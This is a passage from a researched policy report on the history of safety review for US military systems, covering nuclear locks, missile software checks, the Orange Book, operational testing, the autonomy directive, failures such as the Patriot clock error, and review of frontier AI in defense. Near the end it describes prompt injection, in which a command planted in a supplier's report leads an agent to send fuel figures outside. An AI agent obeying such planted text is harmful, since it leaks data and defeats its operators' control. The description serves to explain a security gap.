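Wiesner expected the work to be finished by August 1964. But in 1974, when Greece and Turkey clashed over Cyprus, the Secretary of Defense learned that many short-range weapons still had no locks, and installing them took about two more years. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) had put off a decision on locks for long-range missiles in the United States until a feasibility study was ready. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force kept the missiles' unlocking code at eight zeros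 until 1977, which would have defeated most of the locks' purpose. The Air Force has denied this.

Resistance weakened partly because the locks also let commanders move weapons out of vulnerable storage sites during a crisis without losing control over their use. Later locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, which came closer to Wiesner's fourth aim.

### Checking missile software

In July 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wrote to the Air Force about the flexibility and safety of the Minuteman missile. Under the original design, crews launched missiles by the squadron, fifty at a time, and some officials feared that an electrical fault could imitate the launch signal. A lock on the warhead could not correct such a fault. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) contains the papers that followed McNamara's letter, including a separate study of nuclear safety.

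Software created a similar danger. The Air Force's main protection against it is nuclear safety cross-check analysis, in which a second organisation examines any program that could affect the safety of a nuclear weapon. This organisation must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, according to the rules reproduced by EMILSPEC, a website on nuclear ordnance.

The developer mainly has to show that the program does what it should, while the cross-checkers also look for ways it could do something it must never do. For example, a program meant to send a launch command after receiving two valid orders may pass every test of that function and still send the command after one valid order and one damaged message. An ordinary tester might never try that combination, so the cross-checkers read the code and work through the conditions that could lead to a launch.

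Financial independence matters because a developer who is late and over budget has a reason to save money on checking. The Air Force pays for the checking under separate contracts. ExecutiveBiz's *Northrop to Test USAF Hardware, Software for Nuclear Safety Compliance* reports a $99.1 million contract that covered cross-checks and other independent testing for Minuteman III. The checks extend to the data loaded into the missiles' systems. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSCI 13-5206* requires a team to take part in these checks under the two-person rule, which prevents anyone from handling critical material alone.

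The Air Force has kept this system while its methods of writing software changed. An update to the Department of the Air Force's *DAFMAN 91-119* sets out when developers of nuclear software may use continuous delivery, the modern practice of releasing small changes often. It also clarifies how independent the checkers must be. These documents show that the Air Force still requires the analysis, but there is no public count of the dangerous faults the analysis has found.

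### The Ware report and the break-in tests

Computer security review began out of fear of leaks. In the early 1960s, an agency could protect a computer by locking it and its operators in a vault. Time-sharing then let many people use one machine at once from distant terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, moved mostly ordinary cargo and passengers but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to plan both kinds of flights on one computer, even though some users had no security clearance.

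In October 1967, ARPA (now DARPA) organised a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), concluded that existing technology could not protect classified information on a computer shared with uncleared users. Everything in the report could be found in a good technical library, but the Defense Science Board classified it, partly because people would treat it as official policy.

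Break-in tests supported Ware's conclusion. In the early 1970s, two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, attacked Multics, a time-sharing system designed with unusual attention to security. They found several ways in and planted a hidden entrance in the developers' copy of the software, from which it could spread to customers. Their work showed that testers who find and repair individual faults still can't know whether others remain.

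A panel convened by the Air Force in 1972 proposed sending all requests for information through one part of the system, which would compare them with the security rules. This part had to be protected from tampering and small enough to analyse completely. An evaluator could then study a few thousand lines of code instead of the whole operating system. The panel estimated that the lack of such systems was costing $100 million a year.

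*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes what became of this idea. Lipner worked on security for both the government's advisers and a computer manufacturer, so he saw the later disputes from two sides. The Air Force tried to pay for a secure version of Multics but cancelled the project in 1976, partly because some senior officials believed industry would solve the problem without help. By the end of the 1970s, Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, had persuaded the Defense Department to set standards for commercial products instead of building its own.

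### The Orange Book

In 1981, the Pentagon established an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency. Two years later the centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book. Manufacturers submitted products voluntarily, and government evaluators decided which class each product met.

| Class | Main requirement, in simplified form | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
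| C2 | Individual logins and a record of each user's actions | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A more rigorous structure and a formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The Orange Book's designers had expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move quickly to the higher classes, which were meant for machines that held secrets at different classification levels. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations, some of which were repeat evaluations of the same product, were in class B2 or above.

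Evaluators and manufacturers often disagreed about what the text required. An early draft listed IBM's security software as an example of C2, but evaluators rated it C1, apparently because a new file could contain data from a deleted one. In 1988, someone on a shared discussion forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By then, evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even for the lower classes, so manufacturers paid staff to write documents their own engineers did not use.

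These disputes took time, and each new version of a product needed another evaluation, so a cautious agency had to choose between an approved product and a current one. Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in the summer of 1995, after Microsoft had released a newer version, and the rating did not cover networked computers. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and received its rating in late 1999, about three months before its successor, Windows 2000, went on sale.

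The stricter systems were also awkward to use. Their rules kept a program that was handling secret information from writing to a file that less-cleared people could read. This prevented leaks, but an officer who opened a secret message might then be unable to answer an ordinary one from the same program. The Naval Research Laboratory found in an experiment that such a system was almost unusable for military messages. Few customers wanted these products, and in 1990 the computer company Digital Equipment cancelled one that was meant for class A1.

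The government tried to create demand with a 1987 policy called "C2 by '92", which required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information. More products passed, and features such as individual logins and activity records became common, though Lipner doubts that anyone can show the Orange Book was responsible. An international scheme replaced the Orange Book from 1999. By then, independent researchers were finding faults in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better under attack than others. In 2014, the American part of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, but it kept narrow tests of particular features.

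### The operational testing office

Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983, the year the Orange Book appeared. A presidential panel had already criticised weapons testing in 1970, and Deputy Secretary David Packard had responded by creating the post of central test director. Defense AT&L (2014), a Pentagon magazine, describes the director as responsible for all testing in the department. But the director worked inside the organisation that was buying the weapons.

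At a Senate hearing in June 1983, Senator William Roth said that contractors wanted to start production quickly, and so did officials, because "their names, their reputations are at stake". Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) quotes him as adding that haste could be beneficial if someone independent checked the weapon. At the same hearing, auditors testified that the Pentagon had too few aerial targets and too little equipment for simulating enemy electronic warfare. It was therefore fielding major weapons with "little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities", according to GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983).

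The idea had support in both parties. Foelber, Hamm and Asman argued for it in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that favoured a strong military. The Pentagon's leaders raised "vehement objections", according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* Congress passed the law that autumn, but the department did not have a director in place until 1985.

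The law is meant to protect the director from the rest of the department. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian with the Senate's consent, without regard to political affiliation. The president can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The office, known as DOT&E, reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

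The director's strongest power is over the tests. The services cannot begin operational testing of a major weapon until the director approves the plan, and they normally cannot start full production until the director has reported on the results. A service can still go ahead after a bad report, as the Army did with DCGS-A. Tests also cost the services money and delay their programs, so the services have a lasting reason to want fewer of them.

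Operational testing is partly a safety review, because a weapon that fails in combat can kill its crew. The office also monitors live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at vehicles and aircraft to learn what would happen to the people inside.

The office has lasted for more than four decades, but it has not always kept the support of Congress, which created it. In *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, POGO, which campaigns for stricter testing, describes a later attempt by Congress to weaken the office. The Secretary of Defense cut the office's staff sharply in 2025.

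### The directive on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The kind of weapon it mainly restricts had caused no known accidents, although automated Patriot missile batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive, has written that the services did not know which autonomous weapons they were allowed to develop. The directive was meant to settle that question and to prevent accidents. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on such weapons two days before Carter signed, too late to have prompted the policy.

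The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that flies itself to a radar station an operator has chosen is therefore only semi-autonomous. If the drone searches an area and selects which radar to attack, it is autonomous and normally needs a special review.

Senior officials conduct this review before formal development begins and again before the weapon reaches the troops. In the 2012 version, the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all had to approve. Before development, they check that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment and limits attacks to the time and area the commander intended. They also review the test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. Before fielding, they need evidence that the weapon works as planned, that operators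 understand its controls, and that it can be used lawfully.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from special review, including semi-autonomous weapons. A ship's gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles under human supervision is also exempt, because a person could not react quickly enough to aim it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind the adoption-capacity theory, ran the office that led the revision. The new version created a working group to help programs prepare for review and added the department's ethical principles for AI. It also requires a new review if changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings make it substantially different. The department revised the directive again in 2026.

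Outsiders know very little about how the Pentagon has used the review. It has not published a list of weapons that passed or failed, and in November 2023 a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether it was reviewing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. A year later, Congress required regular reports on approvals and deployments. The department may be classifying its decisions, or developers may be keeping a person in charge of choosing targets, partly to avoid the review. If so, the directive would be influencing designs without rejecting any, but there is not enough public information to confirm this.

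### Which conditions recur

The five kinds of review had different origins, and their sponsors had different amounts of power over the organisations they wanted to restrain.

| Review | Trigger | Sponsor | Who could stop or limit a system | Who paid for delay | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks | Armed American weapons in allied hands | A congressional committee and the White House | The holder of the code | Commanders, in readiness | Yes, after slow installation |
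| Missile software checks | Fear of an accidental or unauthorised launch | The Air Force | Air Force safety officials | The missile programs | Yes |
| Orange Book | Secrets on shared computers | Air Force and Pentagon specialists | Evaluators, by refusing a rating | Manufacturers | No, narrower tests replaced it |
| Operational testing office | Weapons fielded without realistic tests | Members of Congress | The director for tests, the Secretary for production | The services | Yes, with a smaller staff since 2025 |
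| Autonomy directive | Uncertainty about future weapons | The Pentagon's policy office | Three senior officials | The program seeking approval | Yes, with revisions |

Fear of a catastrophe helped most when people could picture exactly how it would happen. Members of Congress had seen the sentry on the runway, and a lock was an obvious solution. A leak from a shared computer was harder to imagine and might never be discovered, so computer security advocates needed break-in tests to demonstrate the danger.

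Outside backers of safety review had the most influence when they controlled something the services wanted. Kennedy could withhold weapons from Europe, and Congress could require a test report before full production. The Orange Book's sponsors could deny a product a rating, but for the book's first few years agencies could usually buy unrated products. Even after the 1987 policy, the government was too small a customer to change how companies designed their software.

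Separate funding also protected the reviews. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for the locks from its own budget, and the Air Force pays its cross-checkers under separate contracts. Under the Orange Book, by contrast, manufacturers had to pay for documents and delays themselves in the hope of later sales, many of which never came.

A testable standard is more complicated, because a test can measure the wrong thing. The standard for a nuclear lock is simply that the weapon must not work without the code. The Orange Book had by far the most detailed standard of the five, but a product could meet the requirements for its lower classes and still be easy to attack. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment, which cannot be measured, so the requirement is easy to keep and hard to enforce.

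These conditions come from cases in which someone built a safety review, so we cannot tell from them how often the same conditions led to no review. Missile warning computers posed at least as great a danger as Minuteman's software, yet their faults drew wide attention only after false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

Two of the reviews also fit the pattern poorly. The Air Force wrote the cross-check rules for its own missiles. It faced some outside pressure, since Kennedy (1963) had approved procedures for setting nuclear safety rules, but no outside patron has had to defend the analysis in public. An accidental launch would be a disaster for the Air Force too, and checking software on the ground does not slow a launch crew. A service may therefore restrain itself when it fears the same accident as everyone else and the check hinders it little in combat.

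The directive breaks the pattern more clearly. It has survived since 2012 without an outside patron, its own budget or a measurable standard. It exempts most of the automated weapons the services already had, and it gave developers permission as well as limits. It may have lasted because it has rarely forced the services to give up something they wanted.

The Navy is an exception in the opposite direction. Its nuclear weapons were as dangerous as the Air Force's, and Kennedy's 1962 order covered those on carriers in European waters, but Navy weapons at sea generally stayed without coded locks. The Navy had a good argument against locks, since allied troops did not have access to its ships and a submarine might be unable to receive a code. The congressional committee that had first demanded locks agreed with the Navy. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, complained that officials had gone "a little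 bit further than we had anticipated" by including American ships. Missile submarines had no coded control until the 1990s and relied instead on requiring several crew members to act together.

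## When was safety review missing or too late, and what followed?

Coded locks and software checks made it less likely that someone would launch an American nuclear weapon without an order, but they could not prevent an order based on a false warning. Warnings of a missile attack came through the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. Its computers combined satellite and radar data and sent the results to the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

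### False missile warnings at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, these computers showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD had been testing software on the machines that produced live warnings, and a simulated attack reached the real displays. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers doubted the warning from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm and the radar sites detected no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

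NORAD had recognised the danger of testing on live machines. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that it had recommended a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. After test data caused a false alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million. GAO had also criticised the warning system, and the Air Force accepted the criticism in September 1979 but did not act on it effectively. However, GAO's reports were mainly about weak management, inadequate computers and an unreliable power supply, so following them might not have kept the test data off the screens.

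The next false warning came from a message that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check its communication lines. The message had the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began changing some zeros to twos. SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more eighteen seconds later. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

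Duty officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, gives their reasons. Some satellites and radars also sent data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, and those data showed no launches. The numbers changed without any pattern and differed between command posts. On 6 June, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack appeared again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

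Better message design would have made the failure of the 46-cent chip harmless. NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending to the other command posts. NORAD added a display of outgoing messages and automatic checks for altered data, and changed the line test so that it no longer looked like a warning. SAC's duty officers had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, they would now compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first.

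Official reviewers disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater thought the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In 1979 alone, officers held 1,544 routine conferences about doubtful data and another 78 about possible threats. This practice probably helped them recognise errors, but Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, saw a "complacency" about false alerts that disturbed him. In 1985, GAO found that false reports were still occurring.

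### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that can track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military planes.

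*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reports that Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. The airliner was climbing inside its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the ship's crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The misidentification probably began with awkward equipment. An operator selected the airliner on his console and checked its identification signal. The console marker followed the plane, but the area from which the equipment accepted replies stayed at the airport until he moved it by hand. He left it there for almost 90 seconds. The equipment apparently picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, and he identified the plane as an F-14.

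The error about altitude is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, could not show altitude. A petty officer called out that the plane was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's air defense adviser passed this on without checking his own display. Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision.

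The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because an unidentified plane from a military airfield was still approaching and not answering warnings. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner. But he was not a neutral judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving outside its corridor, and in 1992 he acknowledged that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters.

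The Navy already knew that its ships could endanger airliners. On 8 June, the frigate *Halyburton* had ordered a British Airways flight near Dubai to turn, which brought it close to another civilian plane. Fogarty found that ships in the Gulf still lacked enough current information about airline routes and schedules. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), published three weeks after the shooting, judged the operational tests of six weapon systems inadequate, including the version of Aegis for a new class of destroyer. GAO later told Congress that the tests had not simulated the stress of combat well, partly because the crews knew the test range.

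An earlier accident had also made crews quicker to fire. In May 1987, the frigate *Stark* did not shoot at an approaching Iraqi jet, which then hit the ship with missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Pentagon revised its rules to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be attacked before firing. The change addressed the mistake made on the *Stark* but increased the risk that a crew would fire on an aircraft that posed no threat.

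After the airliner was destroyed, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, identification equipment that follows the selected aircraft, and exercises that include simulated airliners. The defense secretary promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy disciplined nobody, but it started a research program on decisions under stress.

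### The Patriot's clock in 1991

The Army designed the Patriot missile system to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, where each battery would move every few hours. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriots stayed in one place for days and defended against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as the original targets. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer converted time.

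When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be a moment later. It then searched only a small area around that point, called the range gate. To make the prediction, the computer needed the time in seconds, but its clock counted whole tenths of a second, so the program had to multiply the count by 0.1. After one hour, for example, the count was 36,000.

A computer that works in binary cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. The Patriot's registers held 24 bits, one of them for the sign, so the program in effect used 838,860 divided by 8,388,608. That is about 0.0999999046, which is too small by 0.0000000954. Over 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error grew to:

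3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the final shift would be about 575 metres, still far too large for the system to track its target. A shift of 55 metres was 20 percent of the range gate, so the gate was about 275 metres across. The system lost its target once the shift reached half that width, after about 20 hours. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and its gate had shifted by about two and a half times its width.

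The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the software but not to others. A consistent error would have done little harm, because a prediction depends on the difference between two times, and most of the error would have cancelled out.

The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, from Israeli data showing the 20 percent shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems that long, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Nobody used the Israeli figures to work out the 20-hour limit, although this would have taken only simple arithmetic. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero.

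The corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents cited in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). GAO found that it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army had depended on Israel for the data because American commanders refused to attach recorders to their own Patriots, fearing the recorders might shut the system down. After the war, the Army tested how the system behaved over long runs.

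### The Patriot shoots down friendly aircraft in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers thought they were under attack. The plane's system for identifying itself as friendly had failed. The British inquiry, quoted in The Register (2004), described the American troops as inexperienced, "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", and without equipment that could have helped them identify the plane.

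On 2 April, a Patriot killed the American pilot Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which attacked the radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion, so two of the eleven objects they destroyed were friendly aircraft.

The Army had seen the identification problem before the war. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing that acknowledged that too few aircraft had been correctly identified in past exercises and tests in the region. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that the fault was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that a thorough repair had never attracted enough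 support.

SpaceNews reported that the board also concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The Army's briefing recommended manual operation, which would give crews more time to check the computer's decisions. Automatic firing is useful when a battery is under heavy missile attack and may have only seconds for each shot, but crews in Iraq faced few enemy missiles and many friendly planes.

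### Could anyone trust such software?

Computer scientists were arguing about the reliability of military software before the *Vincennes* and Patriot failures. The American group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of an electronic mailing list at Xerox's research centre in California in 1981. Three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, published a critique of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative in 1984. They rejected the idea that artificial intelligence would let weapons deal with the confusion of war. They argued that a program could apply rules to situations its designers had foreseen, but that battles would produce situations they had not foreseen.

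They also feared that promises of intelligent machines would encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear war. They had grounds for concern, because DARPA's own plan said it expected defense against nuclear missiles to depend almost completely on automated systems. Supporters answered that the initiative was a research program, and that only research could show what such machines could do. This reasonably justified the research, but not DARPA's promises to Congress to meet specific dates.

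The argument became better known through David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent years advising the Navy. In June 1985, he resigned from a panel on computing for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. He argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the system's software, though he had no objection to military work.

Engineers cannot infer from a few tests that software will work, as they can with a bridge, where small changes in load usually have small effects. A program has far more possible states than anyone can test, and one wrong digit can make it fail completely. Ordinary military software becomes reliable after users find its faults and programmers correct them. But the first realistic test of a missile defense would be a nuclear attack, which would be over before anyone could repair the program. The designers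 would also have to guess how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave.

The panel Parnas had left, later known as the Eastport group, replied in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the system had the right structure. It proposed many battle stations that needed little coordination, so that if one failed, the others could continue. The group did agree with the critics that the Pentagon's earlier designs had treated software as something to add at the end. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's best-known operating system, also saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the software.

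Parnas answered that separate stations would still need to share data to tell warheads from decoys, and that copies of one program could all contain the same fault. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories cited the telephone network as a large system that worked, although millions of people tested that network every day and a few lost calls did little harm. In January 1990, an error in AT&T's switching software spread from one exchange to the next and blocked about half of the company's long-distance calls for nine hours.

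Much of the disagreement was about how reliable a missile defense had to be. Reagan spoke of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which would require near perfection. Some supporters wanted only to make a Soviet attack too uncertain to attempt, and a flawed system might do that. Parnas's case was stronger against Reagan's goal than against this more modest one. The Patriot's clock error later fit his account closely, since it appeared only when soldiers used the system in a way its designers had not expected. The Army wrote a correction within five days of receiving the Israeli data, but it came too late to help at Dhahran, and a nuclear attack lasting about half an hour would have left no time for one.

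### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason for pessimism in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems are so complex that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot understand in time. If the parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly causes the next, people have little chance to intervene. Such systems will occasionally have serious accidents even if everyone works carefully. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices add parts that can fail. NORAD's false warnings in 1980, for example, came from messages meant to check that the lines were working.

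Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. One example was aircraft carriers, where sailors with an average age of about 20 launch and land jets on a short, moving deck. The researchers attributed the low number of accidents to constant training, several people checking the same thing, and leaders who put safety first. They also found that even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

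Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear weapons. He expected the record to support the more optimistic theory, because nobody had ever set one off by accident, but he found many close calls. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba towards Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two. In 1979, NORAD's computers also mixed a test with live data.

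Sagan thought organisations learn poorly from such events because their members have reasons to protect themselves. An official who blames a cheap chip, for example, does not have to explain why the design let one chip failure set off a false warning of attack. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed good management could prevent every accident, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

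The theories are difficult to test against each other. A false alarm that does no damage can count as evidence of a fragile system or of safeguards that worked, which is roughly why GAO and the two senators disagreed about NORAD. Some accidents also fit Perrow's theory better than others. On the *Vincennes*, a badly designed control, unusual radio conditions and a gun battle combined within seven minutes. The Dhahran disaster fits less well because it came from a single known error, which grew steadily for four days and which a restart would have removed.

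If an accident has one cause, a reviewer can look for that cause and require a repair. If an accident comes from the interaction of many parts, another check may not help, and the reviewer may need the power to make the system simpler or slower, or to stop it from being built.

### Would review have helped?

A list of disasters is not enough to answer this question, because it leaves out systems that received equally serious warnings and never failed, and accidents that reviews prevented, which usually leave no public record. A fair test would compare similar systems with and without review, but nobody has published such a comparison for military computing.

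Warnings also look clearer after an accident. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) notes that auditors had found 49 postponed requirements in the warning system, along with other problems. With so many complaints on record, an investigator could have found an earlier warning for almost any failure. A more useful test is whether a particular measure, available at the time, would have interrupted the events that followed.

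By this standard, the case for review is strongest for the 1979 alarm, since a separate test computer would have kept the simulated attack off the live displays. A 20-hour limit would also have let the Dhahran battery look for the Scud in the right place. The battery might still have missed, since GAO later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of Patriot engagements in that war. The case is weaker for the *Vincennes*, because Crowe's argument leaves open whether a correct altitude would have changed the decision.

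Some form of review had taken place in most of these cases. Auditors had examined NORAD's computers, and exercises had exposed the Patriot's trouble with friendly aircraft. But neither check had the kind of backing that Kennedy gave the nuclear locks. The auditors could not make the Air Force pay for repairs, and the Patriot went to war despite its poor results in exercises.

People did catch several errors in time, and they usually had information that did not come through the faulty equipment.

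| Event | Other evidence available | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Satellite and radar data that showed no attack | Rejected the warning within minutes |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Ground radars, which could confirm an attack only minutes later | Reported a false alarm |
| Frigate *Sides*, 1988 | Its own tracking of Iran Air 655 | Judged the plane harmless |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct altitude on consoles, which the adviser did not check | Fired |
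| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Little, because the battery lacked some of its communications equipment | Fired |

The *Sides* is an especially useful comparison because it was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and tracked the same airliner. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says the *Sides* crew identified the plane as non-hostile only seconds before the *Vincennes* fired. But the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, so the comparison doesn't show whether its crew had better judgment or easier conditions.

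The Soviet case suggests that the problem also existed outside American institutions. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. He reported a false alarm before ground radars could confirm that it was one. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm. He later said that they could not have rewarded him without blaming the people who had built the system.

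## What safety review do advanced AI systems get in defense use now?

An American service member can use a frontier model on a military network only after an official has accepted its security. No public rule similarly requires anyone to show that the model's answers are good enough for the job. As of December 2026, who asks the four questions of safety review depends largely on whether the model writes memos, helps plan operations or is part of a weapon.

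| Question | Who asks it about a frontier model or agent | Where no public rule clearly assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it secure? | Accrediting officials | Hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads |
| Does it work in realistic conditions? | The office that buys it, the services' testers, and the operational testing office for programs it oversees | Chat assistants, and agents that change after approval |
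| Can it cause an accident? | The services' safety boards, if it is part of a weapon | Agents that only give advice |
| Is its use lawful and authorised? | Military lawyers and commanders, and senior officials for autonomous weapons | Agents that influence the choice of targets without firing at them |

Classified rules may fill some of these gaps.

### Security approval

The security rules for classified and other national security systems come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, which sets out the NSA director's role as national manager for their security.

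Language models make it harder to separate security from behavior. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone plants a command in a document, such as a supplier's report, and an agent that reads the document may obey it. The command might be to send the unit's fuel figures to an outside address. The file would pass an ordinary check because its format is correct and it contains no virus. After an official approves an agent, it may also gain connections to tools and data sources that the official never examined.

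The department has separate rules for using AI to write software. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. The guidance governs how developers work, so it does not address whether an officer should trust a model's advice.

### The office that promotes and checks AI

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) develops and deploys AI across the Defense Department. It also oversees Responsible AI, the department's program for making AI safe, trustworthy and lawful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, a 2021 memo made the office's head the senior official for "strengthening and integrating" data and AI. In August 2025, the Pentagon put the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary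 for research and engineering, who also led the department's side of its dispute with Anthropic. MeriTalk described the move as part of an "AI-first" strategy. The people who check AI therefore answer to an official whose job is to speed up its adoption, whereas the people who check the Air Force's nuclear software must be independent of its developer.

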